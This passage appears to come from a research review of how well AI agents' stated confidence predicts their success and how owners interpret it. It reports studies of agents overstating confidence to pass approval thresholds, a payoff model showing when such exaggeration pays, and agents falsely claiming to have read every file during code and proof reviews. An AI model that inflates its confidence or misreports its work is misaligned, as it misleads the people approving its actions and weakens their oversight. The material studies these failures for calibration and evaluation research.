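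Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested models on a version of chess in which players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. Over 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces to which it had given at least a 50 percent chance of being royal, only one of which was. Results for other models were better but rest on very few captures. GPT-5 mini was correct on 2 out of 14 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 4 out of 8.

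The task may have been close to impossible. None of the prediction methods Joshi tried, including a hand-built tracker with full access to the game's internal state, reliably beat giving every piece equal odds. A calibrated player would therefore have reported low probabilities throughout. Correct captures were also bound to be rare, because each one ends the game. The Brier score for equal odds implies that only about 1 or 2 percent of all captures took the royal piece. Flash-Lite's confident captures took it about as often, so its high confidence probably carried no information.

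The study doesn't show that false confidence caused the captures. On turns when Flash-Lite named at least two candidates for the royal piece, 74 percent of its captures took a piece it hadn't named. These captures don't necessarily contradict its stated guesses, since there are other good reasons to capture a piece in chess. In one game, the model gave two pieces 70 and 20 percent chances of being royal, captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the third piece was royal.

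Joshi also describes research by Pal and colleagues, who found that models' bets and use of tools often contradicted the confidence they had stated separately. This matters more when an owner tells an agent to stop and ask whenever it is unsure than when a gate outside the model decides by comparing the stated confidence with a threshold.

### Judging a patch before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues had one agent write a patch and a second agent, built on the same model, estimate the chance that the patch was correct. The second agent could explore the code but not change it or see test results. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files.

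The table gives the average estimate at each stage. The estimates during the work came when the first agent had taken 25, 50 and 75 percent of its steps.

| Model | Patches correct | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

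Estimates for finished patches were between 34 and 55 percentage points too high. Across all models and methods, the judges gave at least a 70 percent chance of success to 62 percent of the patches that failed, but gave less than a 30 percent chance to only 11 percent of those that succeeded. Much of this asymmetry follows from the high average estimate. A judge that gave every patch a 75 percent chance, without distinguishing good patches from bad ones, would be confidently wrong about every failure and would never doubt a success.

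The judges came fairly close to that, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58 for finished patches. They did slightly better before any work had begun, with 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. With as few as 22 successes per model, none of these differences is statistically significant, though all three are in the same direction.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the judge from how hard the task is. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the agent started, the judge gave it a 45 percent chance of success because it would need the exact name of an outside setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the judge raised its estimate to 82 percent, but the patch failed.

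Asking more than one model didn't solve the problem. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87 percent of tasks, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right.

### When looking for bugs adds information

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the judges to look for bugs before giving their estimates. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 42 to 30 points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. The share of failed patches that judges gave at least a 70 percent chance of success fell from 72 to 45 percent. The extra checking more than doubled the cost per patch, from $0.23 to $0.52.

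When most patches fail, any prompt that lowers confidence will improve calibration. But if it lowers every estimate by 12 points, the order of the patches stays the same, and the owner could have subtracted 12 from each estimate without paying for the prompt. The prompt adds information only if it lowers confidence more for bad patches than for good ones. The table shows the average drop for each group.

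| Model | Drop on correct patches | Drop on failed patches | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt only shifted the estimates down. Correcting the ordinary estimates afterward worked much better, giving an ECE of 1 point. But that result doesn't show that the model judges patches usefully, because giving every patch a 35 percent chance would also produce a very low ECE.

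The prompt to look for bugs seems to have helped Gemini and Claude find real faults, though the difference is not statistically significant for either model. In one task, a patch was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85 percent chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the data further, found that later code would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25 percent.

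### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in another

Kaddour and colleagues' judges became less confident as the work went on, but several models in Barkan and colleagues' third experiment became more confident. In that experiment, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per problem. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem.

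All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so their AUROC rose early and later fell below its starting point. Only four of the ten models predicted the outcome significantly better after submitting their work than after the first call. Models that reasoned before each step did no better than the others.

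In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, an agent estimated its own chances partway through its work. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, a fresh agent read an unfinished record of the work, and its prompt told it to look for signs of confusion. Such a reader may lower its estimate simply because the solution is incomplete. Claude's results support this explanation. Its average estimate fell to 17 percent three-quarters of the way through, below the true success rate, but was 61 percent for the finished patches. If Claude had found real evidence of failure in the unfinished work, its estimate should have stayed lower once the patch was finished.

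The tasks and models also differed, and SWE-bench Pro is harder. GPT-4o's confidence fell, so self-judging agents don't always become more confident. To settle the question, researchers would need to have the same runs judged both ways.

In both studies, changes in confidence predicted the outcome poorly. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, average confidence estimates for successes and failures stayed within 5 points of each other during the work. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Stopping the agent when its confidence dropped would have ended attempts that would have succeeded at least as often as ones that would have failed.

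### Search results and error messages

The tools an agent uses can also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after training to use it. The tool was a search engine for trivia questions and a code interpreter for math problems. To measure overconfidence, they averaged the model's confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

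| Questions | Tool | Confidence when wrong, no tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (trivia) | search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (trivia) | search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (math) | code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 (math) | code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (math) | code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less so. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A crashing program produces an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns something. A page that shares words with the question can seem to support a wrong answer.

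The explanation is plausible, but all the search questions were trivia and all the code questions were math, so the subject rather than the tool may have caused the difference. A better test would give the model both tools for the same questions. The results also come from a single small model. Prompting it to use code cut its score on MATH-500 from 63 to 49 percent, so some of the drop in confidence may reflect its trouble with the tool.

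Search can raise a model's confidence in its wrong answers while narrowing its calibration gap, the difference between average confidence and accuracy. On NQ, search raised accuracy from 16 to 43 percent. The trained search agent's gap was about 53 points, compared with about 72 for the model without tools, assuming that model was about as confident when right as when wrong. On HotpotQA, search made little difference to the gap. The remaining errors still became harder to catch, because the agent was more confident in them.

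If tools have these effects, some apparent differences between domains may come from the tools agents use in them. An agent researching case law mostly searches and reads, while one repairing a database can run a query and see it fail.

### When warning signs appear in long tasks

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence can warn an owner early that a long task is going wrong. Five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, attempted 646 hard questions that required web research. Each model tried every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and reported its confidence at each step.

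Confidence predicted success poorly until the end of an attempt. Halfway through, none of the five measures of confidence or uncertainty had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90 percent of the way through, all were still below 0.70. At the end, stated confidence reached an average AUROC of 0.85.

Early confidence may have been uninformative partly because the main prompt had models estimate how likely the next search was to return useful information, and a useful search can be part of an attempt that fails. For the same reason, the average confidence of 77 percent halfway through isn't directly comparable to the 31 percent of attempts that succeeded. Li and colleagues also used two other prompts to have one model estimate its chance of eventually reaching the right answer. The pattern was the same, so the main prompt's wording doesn't fully explain it.

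The paper's explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another, and confidence in a search that is later dropped is a poor guide to the final answer. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts, 87 percent of attempts included at least one change of direction, and the average attempt had 8.5. Confidence was much more closely related to correctness after the last change. But those steps also come closest to the end, when an agent may be better informed for other reasons.

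Agents' confidence began to predict failure earlier in coding tasks. On 89 command-line tasks, three of the models had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent that has already changed files is less free to start again, so its early progress matters more to the result. Agents did change direction less often on these tasks, an average of 2.1 times. Kaddour and colleagues' judges did worse at the same stage of their coding tasks, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.64, though they were reading another agent's work.

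Even at the end, the confidence numbers are too high. Li and colleagues treated confidence below 80 percent as a prediction of failure. Their results imply that only about half of the answers were right when confidence was 80 percent or higher, and about two-thirds when it was 90 percent or higher. An owner would therefore have to use past results to set the threshold.

Li and colleagues recommend letting a research agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence is low. In their tests, this gave more correct answers for the same number of steps than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dropped. The method suits web research, where a failed attempt changes nothing, but not tasks where the agent deletes data partway through, because the reliable confidence estimate comes only when the agent finishes, after the data is gone.

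An agent's behavior may be an earlier sign of failure than its confidence. Li and colleagues had a second model watch one agent's attempts for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through an attempt, the second model's assessment had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence.

### Task length

An agent can have good reason to be confident in each step of a long task but not in the whole task. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each independently has a 98 percent chance of success, the whole task has only about a 36 percent chance. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so their odds may be better, but an agent that judges a long task by how well the current step is going will tend to be overconfident.

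The effect of length on overconfidence is hard to measure because failure makes attempts longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task needing 20 operations into one of 80. If a study finds that agents are more overconfident on longer attempts, the reason may only be that they are more overconfident when they fail. A fairer measure of length is how long the task takes a skilled person, which doesn't depend on how the agent's attempt went.

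The same problem can make an agent look better at predicting success than it is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) points out that confidence at a given step can rank attempts correctly because the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is nearly over. In three simulated environments, an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58, while a simple formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86. Hathidara therefore also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and the same step. Even after training on outcomes, the agent was better at recognizing which tasks it would fail than at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

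Many of these agents are about a year old or older. For agents released since mid-2026, there is better evidence on how well they predict the time a task will take them than on how well they predict success. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks in areas such as coding, computer use and research. The agents mostly overestimated how long they would take, whereas people tend to underestimate. When the researchers removed clues about time from the record of a finished task, the typical error in estimating its duration grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable, so the agents evidently relied on such clues to judge how long they had worked. These results don't show whether the agents would overestimate or underestimate their chances of success, because an agent that overestimates how long a task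 will take may still be overconfident about completing it.

### Difficulty within one kind of task

None of these studies set out to test the hard-easy effect in agents by varying difficulty while keeping the kind of task the same. Barkan and colleagues' contracts used only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed. Kaddour and colleagues reported averages over a single set of tasks. Comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the models and judging methods also differed.

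Li and colleagues come closer in a check on one model, GLM-4.7. They grouped the BrowseComp questions by how many of the model's eight attempts at each one succeeded, and measured AUROC before and after the last change of direction.

| Questions | Attempts that succeeded | AUROC just before last change | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
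| Easy | 91% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

At every level of difficulty, confidence became more informative after the last change. But these numbers measure discrimination, so they don't show whether the agent was more overconfident on the hard questions. The team also used the same attempts to sort the questions by difficulty and to measure AUROC, so luck affected both.

Xuan and colleagues' math results allow a rough estimate of the calibration gap. The model they trained to use code got 18 percent of the AIME 2024 problems right, with an ECE of 69 points. A model with that accuracy can't be 69 points underconfident, so its average confidence must have been about 87 percent. On the easier MATH-500 problems, it got 77 percent right, with an ECE of 15 points. It was very confident even when wrong, so this error was probably overconfidence too, which puts its average confidence at about 92 percent. Its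 accuracy was 59 points higher on the easier problems, but its confidence was only about 5 points higher. This gives a slope of less than 0.1 in the straight-line model, about as flat as o1's.

This is a strong hard-easy pattern in an agent that could check its work by running code, but the evidence comes from one small model and two sources of problems. Software tasks could provide a better test. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) found that features of the code, the problem description and the correct solution predict how often agents succeed. Researchers could use those features to group tasks by difficulty in advance, then measure how far an agent's confidence falls from the easiest group to the hardest.

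## How stated confidence affects the people who delegate

Permission systems often leave the final decision to a person. The agent describes a change and how sure it is, and the owner decides whether it can go ahead. The agent's confidence then matters only through the owner's reading of it. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its migrations and states 70 percent confidence, but its fluent explanation leaves the owner 85 percent sure. The owner's error has two parts:

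belief − success rate = (belief − stated confidence) + (stated confidence − success rate)

0.85 − 0.50 = 0.15 + 0.20

An owner who knew that an agent overstated its confidence by 20 points could subtract 20 points from its estimates. But people tend to overrate their own answers on hard questions, and if they overrate an agent's work in the same way, their error adds to the agent's on the tasks most likely to fail.

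### What people infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's information about its own reliability reaches the reader. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities, which the participants never saw.

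| Model | Questions | AUROC, model's probabilities | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | academic, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | academic, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | trivia, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the readers' estimates did little better than chance. On the academic questions, readers also overestimated the models, often giving high probabilities when accuracy was much lower. The study didn't group questions by difficulty, but readers whose confidence hardly falls when an answer is wrong will overestimate a model most on the questions it gets wrong most often.

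A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were, sensibly, least confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" and most confident when it began "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An agent that writes more about difficult changes could therefore make its owner more confident in the changes that need checking.

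To see what better wording could achieve, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments where the wording matched the model's own probability. Readers' calibration and discrimination improved, but their final answers to the academic questions did not. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. When people overrode the model in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Unlike these participants, an owner can stop the action or pass it to someone better informed, so knowing which answers are doubtful may be more useful to an owner.

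Familiarity with a subject didn't seem to help either. For GPT-3.5's answers, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50 percent had an AUROC of 0.60, against 0.58 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants were members of the public rating themselves, so the result may not hold for a database engineer reading about databases.

### Advice that is too sure or not sure enough

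When people do see an AI's stated confidence, errors in it change how they act. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, choosing among three options. Each person answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in all three groups of 42, and only its average confidence differed between them.

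| AI's average confidence | Adoption rate for its advice | Gain in participants' accuracy | Participants who noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

When the AI's stated confidence was off by 10 points in either direction, people lost about two-fifths of the benefit of having the AI. Most of them thought its confidence was about right, and their trust in the AI didn't differ significantly between groups. Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents were overconfident by much more than 10 points, but the loss may not grow in proportion, because people might notice a larger error.

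Noticing that an AI is miscalibrated doesn't solve the problem, though. In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants during practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback on every answer. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the fault. But they responded by trusting the AI's answers less, even though the answers were as accurate as before, rather than by adjusting its stated confidence, such as by treating 80 percent as 70. People with the overconfident AI followed less bad advice but also rejected more good advice, and their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly over the first experiment.

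People seem to treat miscalibration as a sign that the whole system is unreliable, even when subtracting 10 points from its stated confidence would correct the error. Correcting the numbers therefore probably helps an owner more than warning them that the numbers are off, though this experiment didn't compare the two.

### Carrying trust from one domain to another

An owner who approves changes in several domains also has to learn how reliable the agent is in each. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this with 240 American adults. Each person worked with one AI assistant on ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on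 pictures. On every question, participants either let the AI answer or answered themselves. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right on the next question.

People carried some of their trust in the AI from one task to the next. If their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was 85 percent accurate would start the travel task with an estimate about 13 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task believing it was 40 percent accurate.

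Some of this link could come from personality, because trusting people rate an AI highly at every task. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted how highly people rated it at the start of the next one, though only when the analysis left out their stated beliefs. Personality can't explain that result, because the order was random.

Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh with each task as the rational standard, which seems too strict. Participants used the same assistant throughout and had no reason to assume that its abilities on different tasks were unrelated, so some carryover was sensible. Carryover becomes a problem when people are slow to correct it, as these participants were. Within each task, their beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies.

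An invented case shows the size of the delay. An owner believes that an agent is 80 percent reliable at migrations and gives that belief the weight of four past results. The agent then succeeds at three migrations out of ten. Bayes' rule gives

(4 × 0.8 + 3) / (4 + 10) = 0.44

An owner whose belief moves half as far ends at 62 percent, about twice the agent's success rate in those ten migrations. That belief matters because people in the experiment delegated according to what they believed. Raising someone's belief in the AI from 40 to 80 percent roughly doubled the odds that they would let it answer. People who were confident in their own ability delegated less.

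Participants found out immediately whether each answer was right. An owner usually gets slower and less complete feedback, so learning is likely to take even longer. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, an earlier study from 2023, found a similar limit. Its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

People also generalize from single tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing how a model did on one question and predicting how it would do on another. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. For example, an owner who has watched an agent handle a difficult query may trust it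 with a migration that looks easier. A weaker agent would have failed at the query, so the owner would not have given it the migration.

These predictions fail partly because people judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for a human. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people wrongly assumed that what is hard for humans is also hard for a language model. A similar tendency appears in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), where participants rated an AI that looked for people near railway tracks. They took off about 30 points when it missed someone barely visible, and about 12 more when the person would have been easy for a human to spot. A model's owner may trust it too little on other tasks after it fails at something people find easy, and too much after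 it succeeds at something people find hard.

### An agent that gains by overstating its confidence

So far, the agent's errors have been honest ones. If an agent's reward depends on being allowed to act, it may also have a reason to overstate its confidence. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, a paper from May 2026, analyze this with what they call a confidence-gated decision problem:

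1. The agent sees a task and chooses an action whose true chance of success, p, it knows and the owner doesn't.
2. It reports a confidence r.
3. The owner approves the action with probability q(r). With a simple threshold t, q is 1 if r is at least t and 0 otherwise.
4. The agent receives a score for the accuracy of its report, plus a reward R if the owner approves.

With the Brier score, and leaving out a term that the report can't affect, the agent's payoff is

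V = −C × (r − p)² + A × q(r) × R

where C and A are the weights on accuracy and autonomy. If p is below the threshold, an honest report earns 0, because the owner refuses. Reporting exactly t earns −C(t − p)² + AR. Overstating therefore pays when

AR > C(t − p)²

The table uses a threshold of 0.8, with C = 1, A = 0.1 and R = 1.

| Task | True chance | Payoff if honest | Payoff from reporting 0.8 | Best report |
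|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edit | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Changing a column's type | 0.70 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Migration | 0.50 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Recovering deleted data | 0.40 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.40 |

The agent overstates its confidence whenever its true chance of success is between about 0.48 and 0.8. Its overconfidence grows from 10 points on column changes to 30 on migrations, which resembles a hard-easy effect. It then disappears on the hardest task, because lying there would lose the agent more than it gains. An owner who plotted the reports would see a suspicious cluster at exactly 0.8.

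If the most useful action sometimes has a true chance of success below the threshold, an agent can't always choose that action, always report its true chance and always get approval. This trilemma arises because an honest report below the threshold is refused by definition. With a simple threshold, the agent can manage any two of the three. It can be useful and honest but sometimes refused, useful and always approved but dishonest, or honest and always approved but limited to safe actions. This limit isn't a problem in itself, since no owner should want an agent to act alone on tasks it will probably fail. The more important finding is that rewarding autonomy undoes the incentive for honesty that the Brier score provides.

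The theorem also defines calibration more strictly than usual, requiring r to equal p on every task. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that under the usual definition, an agent could avoid the trilemma by reporting its average success rate every time, as the base-rate forecaster does. If that average were above the threshold, the agent would always get approval and still be calibrated.

The paper assumes that whatever writes the report also gains from approval, and a designer can change this assumption most directly. In one of the paper's solutions, a separate critic estimates the chance of success and is rewarded only for accuracy. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the critic needs as much information about that chance as the agent has. Kaddour and colleagues' judges fell far short of that, since they could barely tell good patches from bad ones.

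An owner could also raise the threshold to allow for exaggeration. To approve only tasks with a true chance of at least 0.8, the owner would need a threshold of

0.8 + √(AR / C)

If A were 0.02, the threshold would be 0.94. The agent would still overstate its confidence on some tasks, but the owner would approve the right ones. If A were 0.1, the formula would give a threshold of 1.12, but reported confidence can't exceed 1. Even a threshold of 1 would let through every task with a true chance above 0.68. The method also requires the owner to know the agent's weights, and the reward to be the same for every task.

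The paper's experiments support the arithmetic more than the prediction about real agents. Lovén and colleagues drew up to 32 answers per question from a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and used a formula to select one, treating token probabilities as confidence. When the formula included a large bonus for passing the threshold, the Brier score of the selected answers was 41 percent worse than without it. The pattern held for two other small models. But the bonus favored answers above the threshold, so the formula was bound to select more of them. The experiment doesn't show that training teaches a model to exaggerate, or that developers' current training rewards autonomy in this way.

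### False reports of completed work

An agent can also mislead its owner about what it has already done. If it says "I read every file," the owner can check its log and may find that the statement is false. Finding one fault, however, doesn't disprove an estimate such as "I am 90 percent sure this code has no serious faults."

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., September 2026) measured how often agents make false statements of the second kind. The researchers gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service and checking a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. A program then searched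 the log for each file's contents and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared.

By that generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. Their reports were misleading for 80.4 percent of these incomplete reviews. Agents claimed that 52.8 percent were complete and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5 percent. They admitted the gap in the remaining 19.6 percent. The misleading share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, and more capable models in the same family were no more candid. An AI judge sorted the reports into these categories, but the program determined which files the agents had read.

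The reverse probability matters more to a reviewer, who needs to know how likely it is that the agent read everything when its report mentions no gap. That probability is 37 percent, since 366 of these reviews were complete and 622 were misleading.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files.

| Type of review | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read every file | 32% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 42% |
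| Incomplete, claimed to be complete | 58% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 77% |

The candid agents missed the most, but they warned readers in their reports to keep looking. These figures combine jobs of different difficulty, which may explain some of the differences. Smyth and colleagues made the review jobs hard to do thoroughly, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work.

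The two kinds of error affect a reviewer differently. An overconfident estimate makes the reviewer expect too few failures, but a record of past results can correct it. A false report distorts the evidence that the reviewer uses to form a judgment. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a project contains a certain defect, and the review doesn't mention it. If the agent read every file, and so misses 32 percent of defects, the chance that the defect is there falls to

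(0.5 × 0.32) / (0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5) = 0.24

If the claim of completeness is false and the agent misses 58 percent, the chance is 37 percent. A reviewer who believes the claim will estimate the chance at 24 percent, even with perfect reasoning, and will have less reason to open the unread file.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, which would resemble the reward for approval in the trilemma, but they didn't test this. In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring the main agent to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased the number of files read, but in at least 83 percent of the reviews that were still incomplete, the agents didn't disclose that.

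An agent's false report about its work is easier to catch than a bad confidence estimate. People need a long record of outcomes to tell that an estimate is bad, but they can see from the log of a single run that the agent never opened a file it claimed to have read. They can't tell from the log whether an agent understood what it read, since even the agents that opened every file missed a third of the defects.

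## What recalibration and training can repair

An owner with a record of an agent's past results can use it to correct the agent's overconfidence. Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence, which is easier if they know its causes. Researchers attribute it to tests that reward guessing, training that favors assured answers, and models' tendency to state the same few high numbers whatever the question. The evidence for these causes is uneven, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

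### Tests that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points more on average than "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that optimizing models for such tests trains them to guess, like students in an exam, instead of saying they are unsure. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

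Models would make some mistakes even without this incentive. In pretraining, a model learns patterns in text, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but that would lower its score on most benchmarks.

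In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose that benchmarks subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the instructions. They want existing benchmarks to change because specialized hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards. If a wrong answer loses k points, the threshold rule for delegated actions applies, with k as the loss from failure. A model should answer only if its chance of being right is above k / (1 + k), which is 80 percent when k is 4. To do well on such a test, a model has to adjust its caution to the stated penalty.

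The argument explains guessing better than it explains high stated confidence. A test that scores only whether answers are right ignores the confidence a model states, so it gives the model no reason to make that number accurate or to inflate it. In a training experiment that fits this account, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewarded the small open model Qwen3-8B only for correct math answers (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*). Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 34 to 32 points on eight math benchmarks, which its 5-point rise in accuracy could explain, and rose from 47 to 52 on eight benchmarks outside math.

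There is little evidence that penalizing wrong answers on benchmarks reduces them. AA-Omniscience already subtracts points for wrong answers, yet Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to roughly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right. One such test among many may be too weak an incentive, as Kalai and colleagues would expect, or incentives may only partly explain the wrong answers.

### Assured answers and habitual numbers

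After pretraining, developers often have people compare a model's answers and then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so this training increases apparent confidence rather than accuracy. The paper relies on earlier work for this and has no experiment of its own. The claim fits the earlier findings that stated confidence is especially inflated in models tuned to follow instructions, and that longer explanations make readers more confident without helping them spot errors. But neither finding separates the effect of preference training from that of other changes made to a model after pretraining.

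A model's tone is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged on 25 percent of their wrong answers and 11 percent of their right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the questions left out what they referred to, so models had to guess what the user meant. Models answered 471 of these and got 52 percent wrong, but they first stated their assumption or mentioned the missing information in only 27 answers.

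There is more direct evidence that models state confidence numbers out of habit. Wang and colleagues had three open models answer each problem in a large math set ten times. The models stated confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of responses, and their confidence clustered at the same few high values whether the answers were right or wrong. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hid increasing amounts of two models' own reasoning from them, to see whether their stated confidence depended on it. Both models handle images and text. Their confidence fell slightly as more reasoning was hidden, then rose when all of it was hidden.

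Some models tend to state higher confidence when they are right than when they are wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions. After correcting mistakes in the answer key, they found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are rough because the models gave only nine and eight wrong answers. When they asked for confidence in the same answers with an equivalent prompt, it changed by 4 to 8 points on average, which moved 4 to 9 percent of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

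If part of the problem is how a model reports its confidence, asking for it differently may help, as answer-free estimation and the bug-finding prompt sometimes did. The alternatives are to correct the reported confidence afterward or to train the model to report it more accurately.

### Correcting confidence with past results

Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the model's past success rate at that confidence. Suppose an owner has records of 200 database migrations.

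| Stated confidence | Migrations | Worked | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |

The agent was 30 points overconfident at both levels, and the correction reduces its ECE on these records from 30 points to zero. For numbers that don't appear in the records, the owner needs a curve. A common choice, Platt scaling, is

corrected confidence = σ(w × logit(c) + b)

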